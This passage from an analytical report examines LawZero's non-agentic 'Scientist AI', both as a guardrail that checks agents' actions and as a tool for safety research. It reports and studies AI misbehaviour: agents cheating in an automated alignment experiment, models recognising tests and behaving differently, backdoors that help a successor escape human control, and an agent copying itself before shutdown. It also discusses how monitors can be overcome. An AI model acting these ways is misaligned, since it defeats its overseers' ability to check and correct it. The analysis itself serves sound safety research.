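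Investors have put some money into this market. Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million in April 2026 to build models that help businesses forecast geopolitical and market events, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). The deal would value it at roughly $335 million. Its backers include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Their backing shows that experienced people expect businesses to buy forecasts, but it doesn't show that businesses already do so on a large scale. Anthropic, a far more mature company, raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, about 1,600 times as much, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

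Scientist AI would also have competitors in this market. A company that already pays for an agent can ask it for a forecast, and AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. LawZero would have to show that the Predictor is more accurate, or that customers have better reason to trust it when a bad estimate could cost them millions.

A non-agentic product could therefore compete for decisions that are few, expensive and somebody's personal responsibility. It could not displace agents in high-volume computer work where mistakes do little harm and tests catch most of them, which includes much of the programming that now brings in billions of dollars. Work such as preparing tax returns or reviewing contracts falls between the two, and demand there depends partly on the law. In the refund example, a rule that someone must examine each case for 50 minutes cut the agent's advantage from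 $50 to $10, and a Predictor's answers might be enough better to make up for the remaining $10.

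## Using Scientist AI to check what agents do

If customers keep buying agents, Scientist AI could still reduce the risk by checking each action before an agent carries it out. Developers usually test an agent on a selection of tasks before they release it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio calls such tests spot checks because they judge the AI in general from a few cases. He would instead estimate the risk of each query or answer as it comes up and reject any that might break a safety rule.

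A system without goals can check an agent's actions, because working out whether an action will hurt someone only takes a good prediction. In his April 2025 talk, Bengio compared the monitor to a prison guard, who must not be deceptive even though the prisoner may be. He said that existing monitors were too weak and that powerful agents would eventually overcome them. A state-of-the-art agent would be a stronger monitor, but it might deceive people too.

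### From proposed action to decision

Suppose an agent that manages a company's storage proposes to delete 40,000 old files. The scaffold holds the action back and asks the Predictor about it. The company's safety rule forbids destroying "records that the company needs", which could mean several things. The Predictor therefore estimates how plausible each reading is and how likely the deletion is to break the rule under that reading. These numbers are invented:

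| Reading of "records that the company needs" | Plausibility | Chance of breaking the rule | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files that staff currently use | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Those files and any that auditors may request | 15% | 4% | 0.6% |
| Any file that nobody could recreate | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |

The contributions add up to a 2% risk of harm. Half of it comes from the least plausible reading, so an ambiguous rule makes the guardrail more careful. Bengio and colleagues described a stricter version in their 2025 paper. It estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading. If the reading about irreplaceable files counts as plausible, that probability is at least 20%.

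The scaffold then compares the risk with the harm threshold and allows or blocks the deletion. After blocking an action, it could pass the task to a simpler AI that stays within narrower limits, or ask a person. It would also reject requests that rest on contradictory or nearly impossible premises, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

Developers could use the same check before release. The Predictor would review an agent's behaviour during training, flag dangerous cases and help generate artificial stress tests.

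### How much risk the action adds

Some risk exists whatever the agent does. For example, the company might lose important files to a disk failure. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues therefore measure how much an output raises the risk compared with withholding it. For an agent, they compare an action with doing nothing, or with another cautious default if doing nothing is dangerous.

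They make the comparison in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

excess = log-odds of harm with the action − log-odds of harm without it

Suppose the company has a 0.1% chance of losing records it needs if the agent does nothing and a 2% chance if the agent deletes the files. The odds are 1 to 999 without the deletion and 1 to 49 with it, and their logarithms are about −6.9 and −3.9. The excess is about 3.0, so a threshold of 1 would block the deletion. That threshold lets an action multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7.

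| Risk without the action | Risk with the action | Excess log-odds | Decision at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 1.4 | Block |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7 | Allow |
| 0.1% | 2% | 3.0 | Block |
| 5% | 2% | −0.9 | Allow |
| 20% | 35% | 0.8 | Allow |

The fourth row shows why the comparison is useful. Installing a security patch might carry a 2% risk of harm, so a simple 1% limit would block it, even though leaving the flaw open is more dangerous. The first and last rows are more troubling, because the guardrail blocks an action that adds three chances in a million but allows one that adds 15 percentage points. Comparing risks this way makes sense for catastrophes that start out very unlikely, where even a small multiple matters. In situations that are already dangerous, an operator would probably want a second limit on the total probability of harm.

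### Adapting an existing model or training a new one

In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to build the guardrail by fine-tuning (further training) an existing frontier language model. The model would learn to write short explanations of how a request could lead to harm and to turn ordinary text into separate statements that are either true or false. It could then estimate how likely each statement is to be true.

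Fine-tuning is much quicker than building a new system, but the guardrail would start from a model that had learned to imitate people and, in most cases, to please them. That brings back some of the worry that the guardrail itself could be deceptive. The 2026 proof doesn't cover such a model, because the model's original training did not follow consequence invariance.

Existing guard models, which screen what chatbots read and write, are a poor starting point for checking agents. Jiao and Anderson note in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) that developers built them mainly for content moderation. A command to delete a database contains no offensive or dangerous language, and the harm depends on what the command does. Jiao and Anderson gave open-source guard models pairs of cases that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. The models did no better than chance at telling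 the harmful case from the harmless one.

However, the models' internal states contained the information. A simple readout of those states performed about as well as a model given full safety fine-tuning, so a useful short-term guardrail might need less new training than those failures suggest.

For the long-term version, LawZero would train the Predictor from scratch on contextualized data. The 2026 proof covers this version. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming many healthy users would take a long series of bad replies, and the guardrail would have to wrongly approve them all. Suppose 100 users each have 100 critical moments, and 1% of possible Predictors make the dangerous mistake at each one. If the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that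 the figure is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

Many accidents with agents don't require such a long series of errors. An agent can delete a database with a single command, so one honest mistake by the guardrail is enough to let that happen. The proof doesn't cover such mistakes.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

An accurate guardrail can still frustrate its users by blocking many harmless actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The guardrail detects 99% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless ones. It would miss about one harmful action every ten days and block about 10,000 harmless actions every day.

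Only about one blocked action in a thousand would be harmful. If a person spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which is the work of more than 60 full-time employees. Those employees would rarely see a real threat, and many would probably start approving everything out of habit. For even half of the blocked actions to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. The company could get closer to that by raising the harm threshold, but then the guardrail would miss more harmful actions.

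Using the full check only where serious damage is possible would help more. If 10,000 of the million actions can delete data, move money or change who has access, and all ten harmful actions are among them, the same guardrail would block only about 100 harmless actions a day. One in 11 blocked actions would be harmful. The company would have to know in advance which kinds of action are dangerous, and any harmful action outside those categories would go unchecked.

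Anthropic already uses an automatic permission check on coding agents. According to *Research Paper Summaries* (eddyariki, 2026), Anthropic reports that the check has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and misses 17% of the actions it should stop. At those rates, the check would block about 4,000 harmless actions and miss one or two harmful ones every day at the company in the example. Independent researchers tested the check on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. It missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Weighing several readings of a rule should help most with such requests, if the Predictor can do it well.

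### Measured results

LawZero does not seem to have published any tests of its guardrail on real AI agents. The closest work from Bengio's group is a toy experiment in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wanted to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of harm could give too low a number if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest estimate is safe to use, because it can't be lower than the correct member's. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail discards those with too little support and uses the rest:

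estimated risk = highest probability of harm under any theory above the plausibility cut-off

Bengio and colleagues proved that this estimate is very likely to stay at or above the true risk if the cut-off is low enough. For this to hold with at least 95% probability, the cut-off has to be less than 0.05 times the correct theory's initial probability.

They tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. An agent could pull an arm up to 25 times, learning from each payout which arms paid best. The machine exploded if a payout went over a limit, so the agent's reward conflicted with safety, as profits can in a business. The test started with 1,024 equally likely theories about the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would need a cut-off below about one in 20,000.

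In runs of 10,000 rounds per setting, guardrails with a cut-off close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. With a cut-off close to one, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the machine often exploded. At cut-offs in between, the cautious guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. So the guarantee was available only at settings that made the agent nearly useless. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among the unsolved problems, along with the amount of computation required and errors in the learned estimates.

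Researchers elsewhere have tested the general approach on current language models. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents without predictions, agents given predictions of harm as optional advice, and agents that could act only if they passed a prediction-based check. On digital office tasks, the compulsory check improved the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. Three of the four completed less of their work, with drops of up to 8.4 points. Advice alone made two of the models less safe.

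The results were worse for simulated household tasks. With the compulsory check, the share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for one model but fell for the other three. Agents with the check also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) on office tasks and about three times as many on household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the predictions got less accurate further into the future, and that a predictor with good overall accuracy could still miss dangers. If 95 of 100 actions are harmless, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the five harmful ones. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. Perhaps making an agent reconsider helps even if the forecast is worthless. LawZero should therefore also compare its guardrail with a check that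 sends actions back for revision without a real forecast.

These experiments are closer to the short-term version of the guardrail than to the long-term one, because the predictors were ordinary language models that had not learned to give honest probabilities. The experiments show that the approach can help, but a developer who added such a check today couldn't assume that it had made an agent safer overall.

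### Why use the untrusted agent at all?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, see a problem with requiring the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They expect the two systems to cost about the same to run, so if Scientist AI is as capable as the agent and can be trusted, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent.

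A weaker guardrail would avoid this problem but be less reliable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Ball and colleagues prove that for some AI models no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful inputs or outputs from harmless ones. They accept that the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them.

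The theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it does not show how often a filter would fail on the agents that companies build. Bengio and colleagues never promised a perfect filter, and they wrote in 2025 that more research was needed to find out whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. A harder practical question for them is why anyone would keep the agent.

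Using Scientist AI to check an agent's plan may take less work than using it to find one. Suppose Scientist AI chose the actions itself and considered 50 at each step. It would need 100 queries to estimate each action's chance of success and chance of harm. If an ordinary agent proposed one action instead, Scientist AI would need only two queries to check it, one for the risk with the action and one for the risk without it. Combining the two systems could therefore be faster and cost less to run, provided that the agent finds good actions efficiently.

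The saving is smaller if each query involves several readings of the rule and long explanations. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the check and the revisions it led to used over five times as many tokens on office tasks as an unchecked agent. An operator could reduce that by checking only the riskier actions. None of this reduces the cost of training a guardrail as capable as the best agents, but developers could spread that cost by sharing one guardrail among many agents.

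A better answer is that the agent may have skills the guardrail doesn't need. A pharmacist can spot a dangerous prescription without being able to diagnose the patient. A guardrail might foresee that a command will delete customer records without being good at navigating websites or using software tools. It would only have to match the agent at recognizing harm. This works well when the harm is easy to recognize once someone proposes the action, but less well for a long computer program or a new drug, where judging the danger can take as much expertise as designing the program or drug.

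Ball and colleagues argue that in some cases nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out. This limits human reviewers too. A well-calibrated Predictor would at least report high uncertainty, and the scaffold could require that the action first be tried on a copy of the system.

The most practical reason to use Scientist AI as a guardrail is that companies already have agents and won't wait for a replacement. When someone asked Bengio in 2025 how to convince the leading companies not to develop agents, he replied, "We're not going to be able to do that." A guardrail could make those agents safer before anyone has built a competitive agentic Scientist AI. It could also protect customers whose software already depends on a particular agent.

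This is a good reason to build the guardrail, but it gets weaker over time. Once Scientist AI can match an agent's practical skills as well as its understanding, the untrusted agent adds risk but little benefit. Bengio seems to agree, since he regards the monitor as the short-term use and a redesigned agent as the long-term one. The 2025 paper also suggests that strong guarantees would require limits on how developers build the agent, and that a Scientist AI turned into an agent would be a good starting point.

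The guardrail would also have to keep matching the capability of agents as they improve. A guardrail that could check the agents of 2027, when LawZero plans to show its first products, might be too weak for those of 2028. Before a developer released a more capable agent, someone would have to show that the guardrail could still judge it, or the developer would have to delay the release.

### Outside the guardrail's reach

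A guardrail can only stop actions that are sent to it. A company might check every action its agents take for customers but none that agents take for its own researchers on internal computers. Those internal agents may be the company's most capable, and they may have access to its code and unreleased models. To cover them, the company would have to put the check between its agents and every system they can change. It would also need people who can verify that it has done so.

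Operators can also switch the guardrail off or set the harm threshold so high that it blocks almost nothing. They would be most tempted to do so when false alarms were delaying valuable work. Anyone who runs an agent on their own hardware can leave out the check. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that solving this problem takes laws and international agreements as well as technical measures.

Even an operator who keeps the guardrail on has to define harm for it. A bank might define harm as losses to the bank and its customers. Its agents could then damage a competitor or destabilize the wider market, and an honest Predictor would correctly assign a low probability to harm as the bank defined it. Bengio and colleagues regard the definition as a choice for people to make, but do not say which people.

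Some harms are missing from the data. Suppose an agent at a chemical company proposes a new coating that slowly releases a toxic substance nobody has studied. The Predictor might detect that the chemistry is unfamiliar and give a cautious estimate. But if the coating closely resembles hundreds of safe products, the Predictor could honestly estimate a very low risk, and the guardrail would approve the coating.

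## Using a trustworthy predictor to speed up safety research

As a research tool, Scientist AI would help people find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. There may be a fundamental reason why it isn't possible, especially as computing power grows. A guardrail, by contrast, deals with agents that companies have already built.

Even a "no" to the first question would be useful, because it would give governments a reason to forbid such agents instead of waiting for a better design. If the answer is "yes", Bengio and colleagues ask whether researchers could get hard assurances or only probabilities, and whether they could have strong assurances at each step on the way to superintelligence. People would still lead the work, using Scientist AI because they could trust its answers.

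### Where the Predictor would help

Safety research can be divided into five steps: proposing a design, looking for flaws in it, choosing experiments, running them and judging the results. Suppose a team wants an agent that never resists shutdown. Someone proposes interrupting the agent at random during training without lowering its score, hoping this will make it indifferent to interruptions.

The Predictor helps least with proposing a design, because it scores statements and does not write them. A person, an ordinary agent or the component of Scientist AI that suggests statements could propose the design, and the Predictor could then rank it against others.

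The Predictor would be more useful for finding flaws. The team could ask how likely the agent is to copy itself to another computer before a permanent shutdown. If the answer is 0.2, they could ask about possible causes, such as the agent having learned to tell a brief interruption from a permanent one. That would give them something specific to fix. The Predictor could also help choose the next experiment, using the same measure of information gain it would use for a drug trial. A person or a coding agent would then run the experiment.

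The last step, judging the result, is easy to get wrong. Suppose 10% of designs like this one are sound, and 95% of sound designs pass a shutdown test, but so do 30% of flawed ones. A pass raises the probability that the design is sound from 10% to 26%. Bengio warned 80,000 Hours that the most advanced models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. If 90% of flawed designs passed for that reason, a pass would raise the probability only to about 10.5%. An accurate Predictor's estimates would reflect this, so the team could learn beforehand that the test was hardly worth running.

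Some safety research does not need a trustworthy AI. A simple program can check a formal mathematical proof, even if an untrusted agent wrote it. But the program can't check whether the theorem's assumptions are true of the real system, and researchers would need an adviser they could trust for that.

### The developers' plan

Frontier developers intend to have their current agents do much of this research. OpenAI has announced that it reached its September 2026 goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more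 than $600 of computing a day to run agents. OpenAI also conceded that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, safely.

The developers argue that safety research will fall behind if only people do it. Anthropic said in August that automating alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) becomes increasingly important for keeping pace as AI begins to build itself.

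Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives some evidence that this can work. A weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise an AI more capable than they are. The researchers measured how much the training closed the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% in another five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

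The agents' best method also closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to give that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these cases. It concluded that evaluating ideas could become the main bottleneck in alignment research, since agents can produce so many cheaply.

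Two days after Anthropic published these results, Bengio asked AI companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation. He told 80,000 Hours that doing so was a "crazy, dangerous bet". An AI may pass every honesty test because it recognises that it is being tested. If it then writes code too long and complicated for people to read in full, it could hide a back door that helps a more powerful successor escape human control. Bengio wants developers to require very strong evidence that an AI is honest before they let it do this work.

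Anthropic's partial answer is to automate the work that is easiest to check. In a later project, agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to fix one measurable failure, such as deception or giving in to prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Anthropic considers this comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether the fix works, so the result does not depend on fallible human judgment. That is a good reason to automate this kind of research, but Bengio's worry remains. A model could score well on every benchmark and still contain a back door, and no benchmark measures whether a superintelligent agent would be safe.

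The two sides disagree less about evaluation. If Anthropic is right that evaluation will be the bottleneck, an honest system for judging ideas would be valuable to the developers too. Current models are not good at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while guessing would give 50%. The researchers' estimated agreement with each other was 53% before they discussed the proposals, and 77% after they had discussed them and all but the clearest cases had been removed.

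Researchers disagree so much about safety proposals that nobody has reliable labels for training a model to judge them. LawZero's approach would treat researchers' ratings as claims people made, rather than as the truth, and estimate which proposal would work. This is a better goal than agreeing with experts, but LawZero has not shown that its system would identify the proposals that work more often than a system trained to match expert ratings.

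### How good the reviewer has to be

Suppose agents propose 100 designs for a safe AI system, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer approves 90% of the sound designs, so nine of them get through. The quality of the approved pool then depends on how many flawed designs it also approves:

| Flawed designs approved | Sound designs in the pool | Flawed designs in the pool | Share of the pool that is sound |
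|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 | about 1 | 91% |

Even the reviewer in the second row, which judges 90% of all designs correctly, leaves 18 designs, half of them flawed. The team could still save a lot of work by testing those 18 instead of all 100, but building one of them without testing it would be reckless.

A reviewer's honesty affects which flawed designs it approves. Suppose three of the 90 flawed designs contain a back door. An honest reviewer that approves 10% of flawed designs at random would approve 0.3 of these three on average. A dishonest reviewer could approve all three and six other flawed designs. Its error rate would also be 10%, so a test that only counted mistakes would show the two reviewers as equally accurate.

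An honest Predictor would therefore remove deliberate errors, but ordinary ones would remain. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes three ways automated alignment research can fail. The AI may sabotage the work. The research may find no solution, in which case everyone at least knows that it failed. Or it may produce a convincing result with a serious error that neither people nor AI systems notice. Scientist AI is mainly a remedy for the first of these failures. The paper argues that the third can happen even if no AI is scheming, because much alignment research involves vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

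A calibrated Predictor could also reduce unnoticed errors by giving a probability with each approval. If it gave a design a 50% chance of being sound, the team would know it had more work to do. A second review would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. If 10 of 100 designs were sound, and two independent reviewers each approved 90% of sound designs and 10% of flawed ones, about eight sound designs and one flawed one would pass both reviews. But if the team asked the same Predictor twice, it would probably make the same mistakes again, and half of the approved designs would still be flawed.

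### One model chooses the experiments and another runs them

The Predictor can't run experiments, so it can fill this role only if one system can choose experiments while another carries them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this arrangement on ordinary AI research. One model, the Researcher, decided what to try and what to conclude. It described each experiment in words to a coding agent, which wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Researcher never saw the code. The coding agent was always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers' results came mainly from their choice of experiments.

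There were eight tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one powerful graphics chip for up to 40 hours, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits and had no AI help in designing experiments. The best expert attempt at each task became the standard of comparison:

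compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score ÷ computing time the model needed for it

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would take about 17 hours of computing to match what an expert achieved in 40 hours. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

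Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether dividing the work did any harm. The multiplier was 0.80 when Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it chose experiments for a separate coding agent, also Opus 4.8. The difference is well within the margin of error, although the margin is wide enough to hide a moderate loss. The divided version cost $190 per attempt instead of $101, which a safety team could easily afford.

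This is good evidence that the two jobs can be separated, but not that a non-agentic system could do the first, because the Researchers were ordinary models that planned their own work. Another of the tests is closer to what the Predictor would do. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, along with the results of earlier experiments, and asked them to predict each score. Models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between a crude forecast that repeats the previous score and the best forecast that random variation between runs allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

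Safety research is also messier than these tasks, which all had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a major component that was new to the research literature. If safe superintelligence requires a new idea, better experiments on existing ideas may not be enough.

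In a safety laboratory, the coding agent would be the weak point. If the Researcher never sees the code, a deceptive coding agent could falsify a result or put a back door into the model it trains. Jaffe and Sherburn had automatic monitors read the messages in both directions, and they audited each run afterwards. A safety team could also have another company's agent repeat the most important experiments. The team could then discard the experimental code and have people write the final system, which would be slow but only necessary once per design.

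### Speeding up the wrong research

Choosing good experiments also helps people build more capable agents, so Scientist AI could be dangerous even if it is honest. Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will advance. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows how much choosing better experiments might speed up capabilities research.

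One reply is that developers already have models that choose experiments well for less than $300 an attempt, so the Predictor would have to be considerably better to make much difference to them. Safety researchers would gain a judge they can trust, which they don't have now. They also need it more than developers do, because they often can't just run an experiment and look at the score, as people trying to make a model more capable often can.

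LawZero could also give access only to safety teams and have the guardrail refuse questions about increasing capabilities. This would work for some questions, but the answers to many would help with both safety and capabilities. For example, a method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably would make it safer and also easier to sell.

Even if the Predictor sped up safety research more than capabilities research, an unsafe superintelligent agent might still come first. Suppose that without the Predictor, researchers would need ten years to learn how to build a safe superintelligent agent, and companies would need five years to build an unsafe one. If the Predictor doubled the speed of safety research and made capabilities research 25% faster, the safe design would take five years and the unsafe agent four. The unsafe agent would then arrive one year before the safe design instead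 of five. A pause would give safety researchers time to finish.

### Concepts that the data do not contain

The Predictor learns from what people have written and measured, but nobody has written a full account of what makes a superintelligent agent safe. The right account may depend on a concept that doesn't exist yet. In 1800, a doctor checking whether a well was safe could ask if the water was clear or smelled bad, but not if it contained cholera bacteria, because nobody had discovered them. If alignment research is at a similar stage, researchers may be asking the Predictor the wrong questions.

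Bengio partly accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that his guarantees cover only statements in natural language, and the network could contain other beliefs that nobody can query. But he expects the Predictor to handle sentences it has never seen, because it can work out their meaning from the words. It would look for explanations that best fit the data, so it might describe a new concept in familiar words, just as someone in 1800 could have suggested that tiny living things in water cause disease.

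Researchers could also ask about events instead of concepts. The doctor could have asked how likely people were to fall ill after drinking from the well, and records of past illness would have helped answer that. A safety team could ask how likely an agent is to disable its activity log within a year, without first defining "aligned". The team would still have to think of each dangerous event or describe harm broadly enough to include it.

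Where the data are too thin, the Predictor should report low confidence, so researchers would know not to rely on it. But it might not do this for superintelligence. All the agents in the data would be weaker than a superintelligent one, and perhaps none of them could have escaped human control if it had tried. The Predictor might treat their good behaviour as weak evidence about an agent that could escape, or it might treat it as strong evidence and confidently rate a dangerous design as safe.

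## Whether developers would adopt it without a legal requirement

A frontier developer that used Scientist AI would pay a safety tax, meaning the extra money, time or lost capability that a safer design costs its developer. For a guardrail, the tax includes computing time and the harmless actions it blocks by mistake. For a new model, it also includes whatever research the company's staff would have to put aside. A company that answers to shareholders will pay only if it gets more back:

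reduction in the chance of harm × the developer's own loss from that harm + extra profit from sales > safety tax

Suppose a design costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. On average it saves the world $100 billion, 50 times its cost. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so its expected saving is only $0.5 billion. Paying for the design would leave the developer $1.5 billion worse off on average, so it declines.

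The developer could close the gap with $3 billion in extra sales, about 4% of Anthropic's current $68 billion a year, if half of each additional dollar of sales were profit. Those extra sales would count for three times as much in the developer's decision as the risk of its own destruction.

The calculation leaves out the harm that executives and their families would also suffer in a catastrophe. But an executive who expects a competitor to build the dangerous system anyway may see little point in holding back.

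### Why each developer leaves it to the others

Suppose there are five such developers, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all five. Each one that adopts the design pays $2 billion and saves every developer $0.5 billion. One developer's position then depends on what the other four do:

| This developer's choice | The other four adopt | The other four decline |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
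| Decline | Gains $2 billion | Gains nothing |

All five would be better off if they all adopted the design, but each is $1.5 billion better off declining, whatever the others do. Bengio described the same kind of trap to 80,000 Hours in April 2026, calling the companies' behaviour "locally rational" because a company that held back a dangerous model would drop out of the race and become irrelevant.

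When Bengio explained why the companies had not tried a different method, he talked less about money than about attention. The people he had spoken to inside the leading companies were so focused on short-term survival that they put all their effort into small changes to their current method. They could afford to try another, but they would have to reassign people and rewrite code. Bengio blamed fierce competition for this, not bad intentions. He also thought the companies didn't really understand his proposal, and conceded that he had not yet published the mathematics. He and his colleagues have since published it, so the companies now have less excuse for not understanding the proposal. He had been blunter at Davos in 2025, saying that agents were where companies could make "the fast buck" (Fortune, 2026).

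Sceptics can accept most of this account and still conclude that companies won't adopt the method. A developer can test a small improvement within weeks and sell it in the next model. But a new training objective might produce worse models for a year before it produced better ones, and customers could leave in the meantime. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved 20% of its staff to Bengio's method would fall behind its main competitor if the method failed.

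Good experimental results might not be enough to persuade companies to adopt Scientist AI. Wiblin worried that the companies were moving too fast to take the results in, and Bengio shared the concern. He hopes to produce enough evidence to get their attention. Allies inside the companies would make that easier, but in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) he urged the people most likely to be his allies to resign.

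### How much of the present method carries over

Bengio expects the safety tax to be small because LawZero changes only the training objective and the way the data are presented. The raw data, the design of the neural network and the standard procedure for adjusting it stay the same. If companies find better ways to give models memory, Scientist AI can use those too. Sorting the data may also take less work than it seems, since engineers would classify whole databases rather than individual statements.

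This is plausible for the first stage of training, in which models learn from existing text. It is less plausible for the second stage, because Bengio and colleagues rule out the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach agents many of their practical skills. Their safety proof doesn't establish that the Predictor would perform competitively without it. Competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about how closely the network can approximate its target and how well it interprets the language of its queries.

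Running costs may also be higher. If the Predictor averaged over eight proposed explanations for a difficult question, it would need at least eight evaluations instead of one.

Wiblin estimated that a developer would need about twice as much computing power to add a guardrail, because it would have to train a second model as capable as the first. Bengio agreed that this was roughly right, although he had said earlier in the interview that a guardrail needs less computing power because it specializes in predicting harm. According to Wiblin, Anthropic already had its Mythos model monitor other copies of Mythos, so it was paying to run a capable monitor but not to train a separate one. For a developer in that position, most of the safety tax would be the cost of training.

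Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. A developer could reduce that cost by fine-tuning an existing model, but would lose the mathematical guarantee.

### What if honest models are more capable?

If Bengio is right that Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, developers would have a reason to adopt it even if they didn't care about catastrophes. Wiblin was sceptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if it made better models. His objection would be stronger if companies had tested the method and rejected it, but Bengio says they have hardly looked at it.

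LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In the first, it would train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure how its honesty and capability change as training continues.

The second experiment has already run into a problem. LawZero found that even a little fine-tuning, on any material, lowers most open-weight models' benchmark scores. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. Suppose a model's score falls from 80 to 74 after Scientist AI training. The new objective may have made the model less capable, or the model may have lost skills that only helped on the benchmarks. LawZero could fine-tune a second copy on ordinary text for the same length of time. If that copy's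 score also fell to 74, the new objective would probably not be the cause.

A good result with small models would still leave a frontier developer with doubts, because the method may work differently at full scale. The developer would also want to compare Scientist AI with its own finished product, which has had reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. If LawZero could show a gain in capability at full scale, that would encourage voluntary adoption more than any of the other arguments.

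### A bet for a company that is behind

A company that is behind with the current method has less to lose from a failed experiment. Suppose the leader's models are 20% better than a competitor's, and the current method lets both companies improve their models by 5% a year. A new method has a 10% chance of making models 50% better and otherwise achieves nothing, so its average gain is also 5%. The leader would risk its position for no higher average gain. The competitor would get a one-in-ten chance of taking the lead, which it can't do by improving at the same rate as the leader.

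When Wiblin suggested that such a company might bet on Scientist AI, Bengio found the idea plausible but did not name a candidate. Catherine Saine, LawZero's vice-president of development and operations, hopes to work with companies including Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build LawZero's method into their existing models. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, published by the Canadian business news site The Logic, reports this hope but mentions no agreement. LawZero had not yet decided what product it would sell.

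Cohere is worth $6.8 billion, by Patriquin's figures, while OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March. A $2 billion design would cost 29% of Cohere's value but only 0.2% of OpenAI's. Cohere could probably afford to fine-tune a model, but it would need outside money to train a competitive one from scratch. A company that adopted the design to catch up would also be tempted to add reinforcement learning if the new model disappointed, and the argument for the model's safety would then no longer apply.

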